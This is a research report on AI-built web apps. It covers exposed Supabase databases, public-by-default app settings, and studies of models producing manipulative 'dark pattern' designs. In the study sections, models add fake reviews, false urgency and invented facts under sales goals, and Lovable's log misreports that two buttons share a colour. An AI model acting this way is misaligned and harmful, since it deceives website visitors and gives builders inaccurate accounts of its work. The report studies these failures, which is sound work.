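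Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. Palmer says it checked only whether a table had a rule, so a table with `using (true)` would have passed. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), a quick scan now runs automatically whenever somebody publishes an app and looks for missing rules, among other things. A more thorough scan runs only if the owner starts it.

Supabase changed its own defaults too, but at first the change didn't cover most agents. In January 2026, Supabase (2026) reported that row-level security was on by default for tables created in its dashboard. Tables created by other tools could still start without it unless the project's owner had turned on an extra setting. Agents normally create tables by writing code, so the safe default left out many people who never saw the dashboard. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports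 that by December, AI agents were creating 60% of Supabase's new databases.

A second change applies to new tables however they are created. Supabase used to make every new table reachable from the browser, with row-level security as the only barrier. Now a new table is unreachable until somebody grants access to it. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) gives agents as one reason for the change, since many of them create tables without human review. The new default began applying to new projects on 30 May 2026, and Abbi Labs, a company that scans AI-built apps, says the default has covered existing projects since 30 October. Tables that already existed keep their old access, so the change does not close an open table that a studio published in the spring.

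This default could also be easy to undo. When an app requests a table that nobody has opened, Supabase includes the exact command that would open it in the error message, so that an agent can fix the problem without help. If the agent runs it on the bookings table without turning on row-level security, the booking page starts working, but strangers can read the table again. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the rules as a single unit, and publishes instructions for agents that handle the grants. The new default's effect will depend largely on how often agents skip the other two steps.

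### How many databases are open now?

Several firms and researchers counted open databases in 2026. Their results range from about 5% to nearly half, mostly because they checked different websites and used different definitions of "open".

| Who and when | What they checked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | Home pages through which strangers could read whole tables | 10.3% |
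| Christopher Helm, May 2026 | Supabase databases behind 670 German websites | Open databases | Nearly half |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | Databases with tables strangers could read | About 5% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | Pages that sent records with email addresses before any login | 21% |

UpGuard, a security company, found 16,326 readable Supabase databases, more than half of which held personal data. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by coding agents. But programmers also use Supabase, and UpGuard's total doesn't separate their websites from those that agents built. According to Abbi Labs, UpGuard asked each database for a table called "users", which may have missed open tables with other names.

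Crissy Field, a German security company, examined a sample of Lovable projects with the newspaper Handelsblatt. KIberblick reports that 24,664 of the projects, or 71%, sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in. That figure overstates the problem, because some database records, such as a studio's class timetable, are meant to be public. The 7,403 projects that sent email addresses are more worrying, although some of the addresses were public contact details or test data. Crissy Field says that its findings are not a confirmed leak rate and that its sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps. The company also sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Some of the leaks were certainly real, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

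KIberblick concludes that little has changed since Helm's count in May, but the figures can't support this because none of these counts repeats an earlier one with the same test on the same kind of website. They also can't show whether Supabase's new default has worked on live websites. Crissy Field's data might allow a first comparison between projects started before 30 May and those started after, because its projects date from December 2025 to September 2026.

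### Apps that were public unless the owner changed a setting

An app can also expose data because the whole app is public when its maker meant it for a few colleagues. This was the problem behind Red Access's count of 380,000 public apps and other assets. Zvi, the company's chief executive, told Axios that his team found them while researching "shadow AI" for its customers. The term refers to employees using AI tools without permission. Red Access benefits when employers worry about shadow AI, because it does this research for customers.

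At least some of the exposures were real. Axios checked several apps itself and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. Red Access also described an app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients at a hospital.

How many apps exposed something sensitive is less clear. Axios reports about 5,000 with sensitive corporate data, which would be 1.3% of the total. But according to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which summarises *WIRED*'s coverage of the same research, the 5,000 are apps with practically no access control, and close to 2,000 of them seemed to expose private data. The *WIRED* passage in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* agrees with the lower number, giving the share as around 40%. It adds that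 some of the apps asked visitors to sign in but accepted any email address.

The companies disputed the findings. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access hadn't given them the addresses of the apps, so they couldn't investigate. Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public deliberately. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said Red Access had given his company only 24 hours before going to the press. He also said that public apps are supposed to be accessible, and that users can switch between public and private with one click.

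They are right that the number of public apps means little by itself. The yoga studio wants strangers to find its website, and many of the 380,000 owners presumably wanted the same. It would be more useful to know how many owners of the apps with private data chose to make them public and how many just left the setting alone, but Red Access didn't report this.

Masad's answer was also incomplete. Until May 2026, only customers on Replit's Pro and Enterprise plans could publish an app privately, so builders on the Core and Starter plans who wanted to share an app only with colleagues had no private setting to choose, whatever the default was. Replit announced private publishing for those two plans on 8 May, the day after *WIRED* published its article.

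The same problem has since appeared in apps made with the AI assistant Grok. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* that researchers had found more than 35,000 that were publicly accessible, some of which exposed patient records and employees' login details. As with Red Access's total, many of the others may be public on purpose.

### Who could read the code and the chat

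Lovable has several times changed a related default that is easy to confuse with the one Red Access investigated. Owners have two separate settings. Website access controls who can visit the published app, and project access controls who can open the project behind it, including the code and the owner's conversation with the agent. A website can be public while its project is private.

Before 6 November 2025, projects on Lovable's free plan were public by default, and only paying customers could change this, according to Lovable's documentation. In a public statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Lovable compared the setting to GitHub's, where anyone can see a public project's code. Many users thought "public" meant only that other people could see the finished app. This matters because users paste error messages, business plans and sometimes passwords into the chat.

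From 6 November, new projects were open only to members of the owner's workspace, and in December Lovable applied this default to every workspace. In February 2026, it accidentally made the chats of public projects readable again while reorganising its permissions. A security researcher reported the problem in early March through the company's security-reporting programme. The people handling the reports closed them because they thought the chats were meant to be visible.

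The mistake became widely known in April, when a researcher publicly described how anyone with a free account could read other customers' chats and code. The Stack quotes the researcher's comparison of two projects by the same developer. Lovable refused access to the one created that month but returned all the code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. This is the familiar gap in protection between new and existing installations, but the older project here was still in active use.

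Lovable first made the chats private again. On 22 April it abolished public projects and made all existing ones private. Lovable had less reason than Amazon or Supabase to worry about breaking live websites, since a studio's booking page works just as well when strangers can't read its code. But the change didn't affect access to the website or the database, so it didn't protect any bookings that strangers could already read.

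## How often do models produce manipulative design by default, and can instructions reduce it?

Researchers have to judge whether a pop-up or countdown clock is manipulative, because no test can settle it the way reading from a database proves that the database is open. To estimate how often models write manipulative designs, they generate many pages and decide whether each one counts. Their rates therefore depend on what they ask the models to build and what they consider deceptive.

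### Fifteen parts of an online shop

In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write 13 components of an online shop, including a search bar, a shopping cart and a newsletter form. Each request was one plain sentence, such as "A widget that displays a newsletter signup option." Three designers examined screenshots of the 312 results and found at least one dark pattern in 115 of them (37%).

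The newsletter forms did worst, with dark patterns in 92% of them. Across all the components, 41 were pop-ups or similar boxes without a close button, whereas only four preselected an expensive membership. But the models were told to write only HTML and CSS, and a close button usually needs JavaScript, so the test itself may have caused some of the missing buttons.

In 2026 the researchers published a larger version of the study, with newer models and 1,080 components. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 each generate 15 components, six times under each of three sets of standing instructions. One set mentioned nobody's interests, so its results measure the assistant default. Another added business goals, such as larger orders and returning visitors, and its results measure a goal-driven default. The third added usability goals, such as helping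 visitors finish tasks efficiently.

| Standing instructions | Components with deceptive design | Share | Deceptive designs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated interest | 189 of 360 | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business goals | 246 of 360 | 68.3% | 504 |
| Usability goals | 168 of 360 | 46.7% | 263 |

Instructions that stated business goals raised the share of components with deceptive designs by about 16 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Usability goals lowered the share, but the drop was small enough to be chance (p = 0.12). Affected components averaged 2.0 deceptive designs each with business goals, compared with 1.6 when the instructions stated no interest. Of the 210 extra deceptive designs with business goals, 175 were interface interference, such as making one option more prominent than another.

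A studio owner who wants more sign-ups would word the goal much as Chen and colleagues worded theirs for larger orders, without asking for manipulation. However, Chen and colleagues put the goals in the system prompt, where an app-building service would write them, while an owner would type them into the chat. Their 2025 version also tested business goals and found a smaller rise, from 36.5% to 40.4%, which was not significant. That version used older models, a different list of dark patterns and fewer than a third as many components for each set of instructions, so it is unclear why the effect was smaller. Both versions found a rise, but the 16-point figure comes from one experiment.

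The rate of deceptive design varied widely by component. All 72 deal banners, the strips that announce current offers, contained it, compared with four of the 72 search panels (5.6%). The rate for membership sign-ups was nearly as high as for banners, and the rate for order-tracking pages was nearly as low as for search panels. These figures combine all three sets of instructions, so every banner contained deceptive design even when the instructions set usability goals. This is probably because a request for a deal banner already implies a sales goal, while a request for a search panel doesn't.

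This also means that 52.5% is an average over one list of components, and a list with more banners would have given a higher figure. The studio's class timetable would probably contain much less manipulative design than its offer of a half-price first month.

The models differed less than the components did. Across all three sets of instructions, the share of output with manipulative design was 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3, 55.9% for GPT-4.1, 60.4% for Grok 3 Beta and 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues suggest that Grok and Gemini did worst because they are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But four models are too few to test that explanation well, and neither Grok nor Gemini differed significantly from GPT-4.1.

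### Is a bright button deceptive?

The annotators in the larger study used the ontology by Gray and colleagues, with its five strategies from obstruction to social engineering. They agreed well with each other. In a follow-up experiment with the same annotators, agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But people can agree because they are all applying the same broad rule, and the rule for interface interference is very broad, since it covers any design that favours some actions over others. Suppose an agent styles the two buttons on the studio's pop-up like this:

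```css
.join   { background: #e63946; color: white; }
.nothanks { background: none; color: #666666; }
```

Chen and colleagues count a design as deceptive if it uses bright colours to push visitors towards an action or makes one option stand out, as when "Join now" appears in white on a bright red button and "No thanks" in plain grey text. By that standard, much of the web is deceptive, perhaps including the green "Book your first class" button, which most people would call honest persuasion.

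Some professional designers reject the standard. Five of 17 designers interviewed for *When Designers Meet GenAI*, by Ye, Hu and colleagues, denied that giving "accept" and "reject" different colours was a dark pattern. One argued that visitors might think two buttons of the same colour did the same thing. Designers have an interest in defending their own practice, so their view doesn't settle the matter. The answer depends on whether the colour changes what visitors choose, and Chen and colleagues didn't show the components to any visitors. By contrast, the researchers who removed the "reject" button from cookie banners measured the rise in consent, so they could say how much harm the change did.

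Another difficulty is that some of the deceptive designs were not visible on the page. In the larger study, the models had to explain their designs as well as write them, and many of the patterns appeared in the explanations rather than in the code alone. For example, a sign-up form can look ordinary even if the explanation specifies that it should appear before visitors may see any prices. So can a bright button whose colour, according to the explanation, is meant to promote a "beneficial action", usually the one that benefits the business.

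The explanations are useful evidence of what a model would do if it built the rest of the website, but the studio's visitors never read them. If the owner puts the form at the bottom of the page, nobody has to fill it in, regardless of what the model wrote in its explanation. Requiring an explanation may also have made the designs different from those owners usually get, since few owners ask an agent to justify its buttons.

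More than half of the patterns were interface interference, so a stricter definition would probably lower the 52.5% considerably. The published totals aren't enough to calculate the new figure, because many components had several patterns. A component with both a red button and a hidden price, for example, would still count under the stricter definition.

Some errors also go in the other direction. The components were static, so the annotators couldn't catch a countdown clock that restarts when the page reloads or a visitor count that comes from a random-number generator. These are among the clearest cases of deception on real shopping websites. The annotators also couldn't check whether claims were true, because the shops were fictional and had no stock or customers. In the 2025 version, the models also had instructions to write realistic text instead of placeholders, so a model asked for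 a discount offer had to invent one.

A simple count also gives a red button the same weight as a hidden charge. Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, proposes a severity index to fix this. Each deceptive design would score one, three or five points according to the harm it could do, and a tool's total would be the sum:

$$\text{DSI} = \sum_i f_i \times s_i$$

Here, *f* is the number of designs at each severity level and *s* is the number of points for that level. Ten pages that shame visitors for declining an offer would score ten in total, the same as two pages that turn a free trial into a paid subscription without warning. The weights are a matter of judgement, but readers could see them and disagree. Lin plans to apply the index to 600 designs from three kinds of AI design tool and has not yet published results.

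### Are the models worse than human designers?

It is tempting to compare the 52.5% with the crawl by Mathur and colleagues, which found dark patterns on 11.1% of popular online shops. The comparison doesn't work, because one figure is a share of components and the other is a share of whole websites. If each component had a 52.5% chance of containing deceptive design, independently of the others, a website with five components would have at least one deceptive design with this probability:

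$$1 - (1 - 0.525)^5 \approx 0.98$$

Real components aren't independent, but a rate per website will nearly always be higher than the rate per component. If this were the only difference between the two figures, comparing 52.5% with 11.1% would make the models look better than they are.

The crawl's search method has the opposite effect, because it searched text and so largely missed visual tricks, which account for much of what Chen and colleagues counted. If Chen's annotators had labelled the same shops by eye, they would almost certainly have found dark patterns on far more than 11.1% of them. The shops were also finished products that somebody had decided to publish, whereas the components were first drafts. These differences are too large to correct for, so the two figures can't show whether models or people produce more deceptive design.

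Chen and colleagues instead compare the types of pattern. The generated components had less social engineering than the shops in the crawl, and more interface interference and forced action. The researchers suggest that models overuse attention-grabbing elements, while people use them more selectively. This could be true, but the crawl would have produced a similar contrast even if people and models designed identical pages, because a program that reads text can find "Only 2 left in stock" more easily than a faint grey button.

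The rate of social engineering is also low partly because the study asked for one component at a time. The crawl found many endorsements, such as customer testimonials, and Chen and colleagues cite research that found the same on complete websites written by ChatGPT. They saw none in their own components, probably because a filter menu or a shopping cart has no natural place for a testimonial, while a whole home page for the studio would have plenty of room for one.

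The comparison of types helps with planning an audit. A program that only scans text would miss many of the deceptive designs in generated components, so anyone who checks AI-built websites also needs to look at the rendered page. A proper test of people against models would give both the same requests and have annotators label the results without knowing who made them.

### Whole app builders

Ye and colleagues tested Figma Make, Lovable and Vercel's v0, three services that turn a description into a working interface. They used eight screens that affect privacy, including a cookie banner, an account-deletion page and a sign-up form with a newsletter option. Sixteen professional designers wrote 127 prompts for these screens, and the researchers ran each prompt five times on each service.

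| Service | Runs with a dark pattern | Prompts with a dark pattern in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Figma Make | 409 of 635 (64.4%) | 88 of 127 |
| Lovable | 420 of 635 (66.1%) | 97 of 127 |
| v0 | 403 of 635 (63.5%) | 95 of 127 |

The three services did not differ significantly. None had a built-in safeguard against dark patterns, according to Ye and colleagues, so the owner of a new studio would not have avoided the problem by choosing a different one.

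The table also shows that a given prompt tends to produce a dark pattern nearly every time or not at all. On Figma Make, 39 of the 127 prompts never produced one in five attempts, whereas nearly all the prompts would have produced at least one if every run had an independent 64% chance. The other 88 prompts produced one in 93% of their runs. The equivalent figures were 87% for Lovable and 85% for v0.

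These rates reflect more than the models' defaults. The designers wrote most of their prompts after an interview in which the researchers had explained dark patterns to them, and some prompts included requests for clarity or respect for privacy. A few instead described a dark pattern in detail. The researchers also chose the eight screens because earlier papers had reported dark patterns on them, so the rates would presumably be lower for a class timetable or a contact page.

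Some of the patterns were plain mistakes. One designer asked Figma Make for a page on which visitors agree to a privacy policy, and the service combined ready-made parts that didn't fit together. The result worked roughly like this:

```html
<body style="background: white">
  <button style="background: blue; color: white">
    Accept and continue</button>
  <button style="background: transparent; color: white">
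    Decline</button>
</body>
```

The word "Decline" is in white letters on a white page, so visitors see only the blue button. Nobody intended this, and an owner could easily miss it in the preview. It still counts as a dark pattern under a definition that ignores intent, but the cause matters for prevention because even a model with good values could make the same mistake.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026, and the services have probably replaced the models described here. Newer models could produce manipulative design more or less often. When Claude Code moved to newer models, the tools it chose most often changed in several categories, so there is little reason to assume that its design defaults stayed the same.

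Published tests also seem to be missing for games and habit apps, and they cover subscriptions only partly, through the membership forms in the shop study and a newsletter-unsubscribe page in the study of app builders. Games and habit apps would need a different kind of test, because much of their influence builds up over days. A screenshot of a meditation app's first draft can show a counter that reads "12 days in a row", but not whether the app later pesters somebody who misses a day.

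### Instructions in advance

Since the usability goals had made little difference, Chen and colleagues tried three instructions that addressed deception more directly. One told the model in a single sentence to "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns". Another listed six things the design should not do, such as hiding important information or forcing visitors to take an extra step. The longest listed 12 human values, including privacy, informed consent and "Help users feel calm and in control".

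This experiment tested the instructions on six kinds of component, two each from the top, middle and bottom of the earlier ranking. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models with the highest and lowest rates, and each model wrote 36 components with each instruction. The rows for no stated interest and for usability goals reuse the matching components from the first experiment.

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both models |
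|---|---|---|---|
| No stated interest | 22 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 54.2% |
| Usability goals | 19 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 17 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48.6% |
| Six things not to do | 16 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 45.8% |
| Twelve human values | 11 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 38.9% |

The list of values had the lowest rate, about 15 points below the baseline, but the overall difference between the five rows was not significant (p = 0.21) and could be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 72 components for each instruction, a comparison of two rows would miss a real drop of 15 points about half the time.

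Gemini's count fell from 22 with no instruction to 11 with the values, while DeepSeek's was 17 in both cases. Gemini's drop would be significant as a single comparison (p ≈ 0.01), but it is the largest of eight possible comparisons in the table, and a standard correction for this raises p to about 0.07. Instructions may well work on Gemini but hardly at all on DeepSeek. A service that tested an instruction on one model and then switched to another could lose the benefit without noticing.

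The values seem to have helped by giving the model something specific to do. Its explanations gave informed consent as a reason to label a product's button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now", and calm as a reason to use neutral colours. The usability goals could have the opposite effect, because high visibility is also a reason to use a glaring banner. Chen and colleagues found several sales banners with vivid gradients that the models had justified as more visible.

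Even the better instructions did not reduce social engineering. Compared with no stated interest, the list of values cut interface interference from 43 cases to 26 and forced action from 15 to six, but social engineering stayed at 11. With the six-point list, it rose from 11 to 12, even though that list explicitly banned exploiting people's cognitive biases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that these instructions are better at toning down a button than at removing false deadlines such as "Hurry, offer ends soon", which are much more clearly deceptive than a bright colour.

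A single sentence in a prompt sometimes made a large difference to what the app builders produced. Ye and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from the designers' prompts and ran each shortened prompt five times on Figma Make. One designer's prompt for a sign-up form included "keep it clear, minimal, and easy to complete." The newsletter box started out ticked in two of five runs with that sentence and in all five without it. Another designer asked for a data-request page that felt "secure and respectful". None of the five pages made with this phrase had a dark pattern, but all five made without it sent visitors through four separate screens.

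Five runs is a small sample, and these are the most striking examples from a large set. The researchers tested about 200 of the designers' sentences. Removing a sentence increased dark patterns in 26 cases and reduced them in four, so most sentences made no measurable difference. More than half of the 26 helpful sentences described the screen in detail, which left less for the service to decide. Detailed technical prompts had the opposite effect in the security experiment with coding agents. The designers were describing what a visitor should see, which they understood well, so an owner may be safer being specific about the page than about the code.

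The four harmful sentences were requests that a non-expert might easily make. For example, one designer asked for the newsletter page to "use a hyperlink with the unsubscribe title", and Figma Make turned "unsubscribe" into a small link beside a prominent button for staying subscribed.

A clear instruction can also fail because the agent misreads its own code. One designer asked for a cookie banner with both buttons in the same colour. Figma Make complied, but Lovable produced a vivid blue "Accept" button and a white "Decline" button, while reporting in its log that both were the same blue. The buttons matched only in dark mode, and the website opened in light mode. Lovable had checked the code without considering which mode visitors would see, so Ye and colleagues recommend that services also check a screenshot of the finished page.

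### Asking for a less manipulative version

An owner can also ask for changes after seeing the page. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the code of 26 web pages and parts of pages, most of which they had filled with deceptive designs. They told it "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back with the same request, ten times in a row. They repeated the procedure five times for each page.

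The results were best after three rounds. The researchers then wrote a longer prompt with 12 rules based on the mistakes they had seen, and repeated the experiment.

| Result for deceptive pages after three rounds | Short request | With 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| No real change, or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Seriously worse, for example broken or with invented facts | 16% | 3% |

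The four-word request, which any studio owner could type, helped in 69% of cases, but it also introduced new problems. When the button for declining an offer had shaming text (such as "No thanks, I don't care about my health"), GPT-4o quickly rewrote the text but often greyed out the button, so it looked disabled. In one case it reversed the meaning of a confusing question, so visitors would have agreed to the opposite of what they wanted. It also changed a product's size from XXL to XL and invented a subscription that customers could cancel at any time. A studio that published those cancellation terms would have misled its customers, even if the page was less pushy.

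Most of the 12 rules prohibit these mistakes, such as greying out a button that works, changing facts or reversing the meaning of a statement. One rule requires buttons of equal importance to have the same design. With the rules, GPT-4o stopped greying out the buttons and invented far fewer facts, although it still added the cancellation promise to two similar pages.

The 91% success rate with the rules is probably too optimistic for new pages. Schäfer and colleagues wrote the rules after watching the model fail on these 26 pages, then tested them on the same pages. One researcher scored the results with the rules, whereas two had scored the results of the short request together. The researchers also left out most forms of obstruction, sneaking and forced action, because rewriting a page's visible code often can't remove them. For example, changing a button won't let users delete their accounts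 if the studio's server doesn't allow it. The researchers also tried the longer prompt on parts of three real travel and shopping websites, including Amazon. It removed some manipulative elements from each, but this was only a check that the method could work.

Countdown clocks, false deadlines and claims of high demand were among the easiest designs to remove. With the rules, the clocks were always gone by the second round. Advance instructions had failed to reduce this same strategy in the shop components. It may be easier for a model to delete a clock already on the page than to write a sales banner without any urgency. However, the two experiments used different models and different pages, and Schäfer and colleagues started from designs they had made obviously manipulative. Chen and colleagues adapted their one-sentence instruction from that study, but nobody has compared giving the same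 instruction before and after a first draft on the same model.

After the third round of revision, GPT-4o found little else to fix and began to break things. The damage was worst in complete web pages, even with the rules. An agent that revises a website every week at the owner's request could have the same problem if each revision included a general instruction to reduce manipulation.

A service could run the request automatically on every first draft, so owners wouldn't have to think of it. The short version would be a poor choice for this because it can make fair pages worse. When Schäfer and colleagues used it on fair pages, only 44% of GPT-4o's third-round redesigns were no worse than the originals. With the rules, which began by telling the model to leave a page alone if it contained no manipulation, a fair page got worse only once.

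## Do builders notice and remove manipulative features that an assistant adds?

An agent can often make a page less manipulative if the owner asks, but owners will ask only if they notice a manipulative feature, such as a countdown clock or a pre-ticked box, and want it removed. One experiment comes close to showing whether they do.

### Three versions of a shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. Ten built a product page that offered the shop's own sneaker, "The Schu", alongside well-known brands. The other ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Everyone then went back to ChatGPT twice with the goal of either selling more of The Schu or getting more sign-ups.

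The participants had to word their requests neutrally, without mentioning a particular element such as a button, asking for a specific change such as enlarging or removing something, or using words such as "force". One participant wanted "more people to sign-up for the newsletter", and ChatGPT chose how to attract them.

The researchers searched the first and third versions for deceptive designs, using the ontology by Gray and colleagues and four patterns of their own. Six of the 20 first versions contained at least one. After the two requests, all 20 did, with an average of five patterns per page and a maximum of nine. Product pages averaged six and checkouts three.

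On one product page, the number rose from one to nine:

| Part of the page | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Banner for The Schu | Moves up and down to catch the eye | Still moves |
| Customer reviews | None | Invented reviews and testimonials |
| Stock and demand | No messages | Claims of low stock and high demand |
| Price | No offer | A discount and a limited-time message |
| Comparison with other brands | None | A made-up table with an exact price for The Schu and only a vague range for its rivals |

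The person who built this page rated themselves proficient in both web development and deceptive design. They were dissatisfied with the page because parts of it were broken and they disliked some design choices, but they weren't among the participants who raised a moral concern.

### What the business goal added

Most of the first pages, which came from plain requests, had no deceptive design. The assistant did much worse when requests included a goal. The researchers counted eight deceptive patterns in the first versions and 101 in the third, so a test that covered only plain requests would have missed nearly all of them.

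However, no group revised its pages twice without a business goal, so revision itself could account for some of the increase. Chen and colleagues compared shop components written with and without business goals, and the rise they found suggests that the goal explains at least part of the increase.

Repeated requests for more sales may also lead to manipulative features, because an agent could run out of honest improvements. The participants made their second request whether or not the first had been enough, much as a studio owner might after a slow week. One told ChatGPT that the website was "still not performing as we expected sales-wise". ChatGPT then shrank the other brands' shoes, among other changes.

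The total of 101 depends on a broad definition. It includes 18 discounts, 17 cases of visual prominence and six of putting The Schu first on the page. A real shop could use all of these honestly. The other 60 are mostly harder to defend. They include 11 cases of testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and seven low-stock warnings, though the shop had no customers or stock.

Krauß and colleagues also gave five participants' prompts to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pages contained 22 manipulative patterns in total, compared with 30 on the ChatGPT pages made from the same prompts. Gemini 1.5 Flash's pages contained only five, partly because it sometimes recommended changes without making them. The problem wasn't limited to ChatGPT, but five sets of prompts are too few to rank the models.

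### What the participants objected to

ChatGPT often described its methods in its replies, so the participants didn't have to work them out. It suggested that one participant add a countdown timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" because this would "create a fear of missing out".

ChatGPT gave no warning in 16 of the 20 conversations. Its clearest caution in the other four came when it suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and said this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions", which was about protecting the shop from annoyed customers. Claude warned explicitly about legal and ethical problems in one of its five conversations, but it had still built the aggressive sign-up page.

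Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. One was very satisfied because they didn't think anyone could manipulate the customers further. When asked directly about the morality of the designs, nine participants gave a positive rating, five a neutral one and six a negative one. Only four raised concerns about deceptive features. Two objected to false reviews, one to flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline, and one to needless urgency.

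More people noticed manipulative features than objected to them. One participant called their design legitimate while mentioning that it contained fake reviews. Another approved of theirs provided the shop honoured the advertised prices and discounts. A warning from the agent might help owners who haven't noticed a fake review, but it would probably do less for those who have noticed and don't mind.

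Participants generally didn't blame the tool. Eleven considered themselves the sole or joint creator of the design, and 17 held the person who wrote the prompts responsible for its consequences. Most accepted responsibility for the page but saw little wrong with it.

### Why the experiment can't show removal

The rule about neutral wording prevented the experiment from measuring removal. Asking ChatGPT to take out the countdown clock would have named both an element and an operation, and the researchers excluded participants for naming either. They also told participants not to edit the code by hand. They excluded 30 of the 50 sets of results, some for prompts that weren't neutral and others because they were incomplete or in the wrong format. The four objections therefore don't imply a retention rate of 80%, because nobody knows what the participants would have removed if they had been free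 to.

They also had little reason to remove anything, because their job was to raise sales for an imaginary shop and nobody published the pages. A studio owner who knows her customers by name might be embarrassed by an invented testimonial. But she also has rent to pay, so she might be more tempted by the extra sign-ups than someone paid by the hour.

Few of the participants were non-expert builders, since 17 of the 20 rated themselves competent or better at web development. But web development teaches people to make pages work, and 15 of the 20 described themselves as novices or advanced beginners in deceptive design. A non-expert builder, such as a yoga teacher, may know about as much about deceptive design as they did. Their acceptance of these pages may therefore be less worrying than their web development skills make it seem.

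The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may add fewer of these features or warn about them more often. It is good evidence that an innocent request could produce a manipulative page and that the person who requested it could be happy with the result, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens today.

### What builders check

Builders spend much of their time trying out what the agent has made, so they have many chances to see its visible features. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) observed 19 students from two programming courses as they built a budgeting app on Replit. Of the 1,830 actions the researchers recorded, 64% involved using the app, 21% were prompts, and only 7% involved looking at or changing code or logs.

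The students mostly tested whether the app worked in ordinary use. They tried a common case, such as a typical expense, in 1,067 of their 1,164 actions in the app, and something unusual, such as a negative number or an empty field, in only 26. Nobody wrote automated tests. They reported something broken in 230 of their 377 prompts and changed secondary features, such as the page's appearance, in 63.

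If studio owners test in the same way, they will fill in the sign-up form and check that the name arrives in the database. They may never try to decline the offer, cancel a membership or wait for the clock to run out, and people can notice many deceptive designs only by doing these things. An owner could test the page a dozen times without discovering that members can't delete their accounts.

Four of the 19 students restarted the whole project, usually because they had asked for too much at once or couldn't fix a bug. Restarting removes everything in the old draft, but the agent can make the same choices again when it writes the new one.

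The budgeting app sold nothing, so the study couldn't test how students react to manipulative features. The students also knew more about programming than many non-expert builders do. Nine of the ten advanced students read some code, compared with four of the nine beginners, so people with no training would probably read even less.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups were about equally aware that generated code can look right but hide deeper problems. Non-developers were more inclined than professionals to let the AI write nearly everything, to prompt again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they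 never did were non-developers.

The groups didn't differ significantly, though, in how strongly they agreed that they tested carefully or that they trusted code they didn't fully understand. How much people coded without AI predicted checking better than their group did. These findings are self-reported and concern faulty code rather than unfair design. Still, they suggest that telling non-experts to be careful won't achieve much, because they already know that the code may be flawed. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review of practitioners' accounts by the same researchers, describes people who asked the AI to find its own mistakes.

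The nearest measurement of how much agent-written code people keep comes from programmers. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 recorded sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. The developers committed 59.4% of the code the agents wrote. In sessions where an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, the figure was 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have written more suitable code in those sessions, or the users may have examined it less closely.

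These figures don't measure how often builders keep a pre-ticked box. They count lines of code, and a committed line may never reach a live website. An agent could also rewrite a third of the sign-up page and keep the single word that ticks the box. The counting method can also affect the results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code written with AI under human supervision lasted longer than human-written code, but the difference was no longer significant when lines were counted another way.

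The developers in these recordings corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of their turns, so people who know what they want are willing to ask for changes. But an owner who doesn't object to the clock has no reason to ask for its removal.

### Descriptions that don't match the page

Owners who can't read the code may rely on the agent's description of what it has built. They may also ask fewer questions about a finished product. In Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context in conversations where Claude produced something such as an app or a document than in other conversations, and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. They were also 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goals, according to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, which cautions that the data are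 only correlational. People may ask for apps and documents when they have less need to question the answer.

*Design Theater* tested whether such descriptions are accurate. The researchers gave 24 requests to five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt) and collected 120 interfaces with their explanations. They checked every concrete claim in each explanation, such as a promise of tabs that work from the keyboard, against the interface. A claim scored one point if the tool had fully implemented it, half a point if partly, and zero otherwise.

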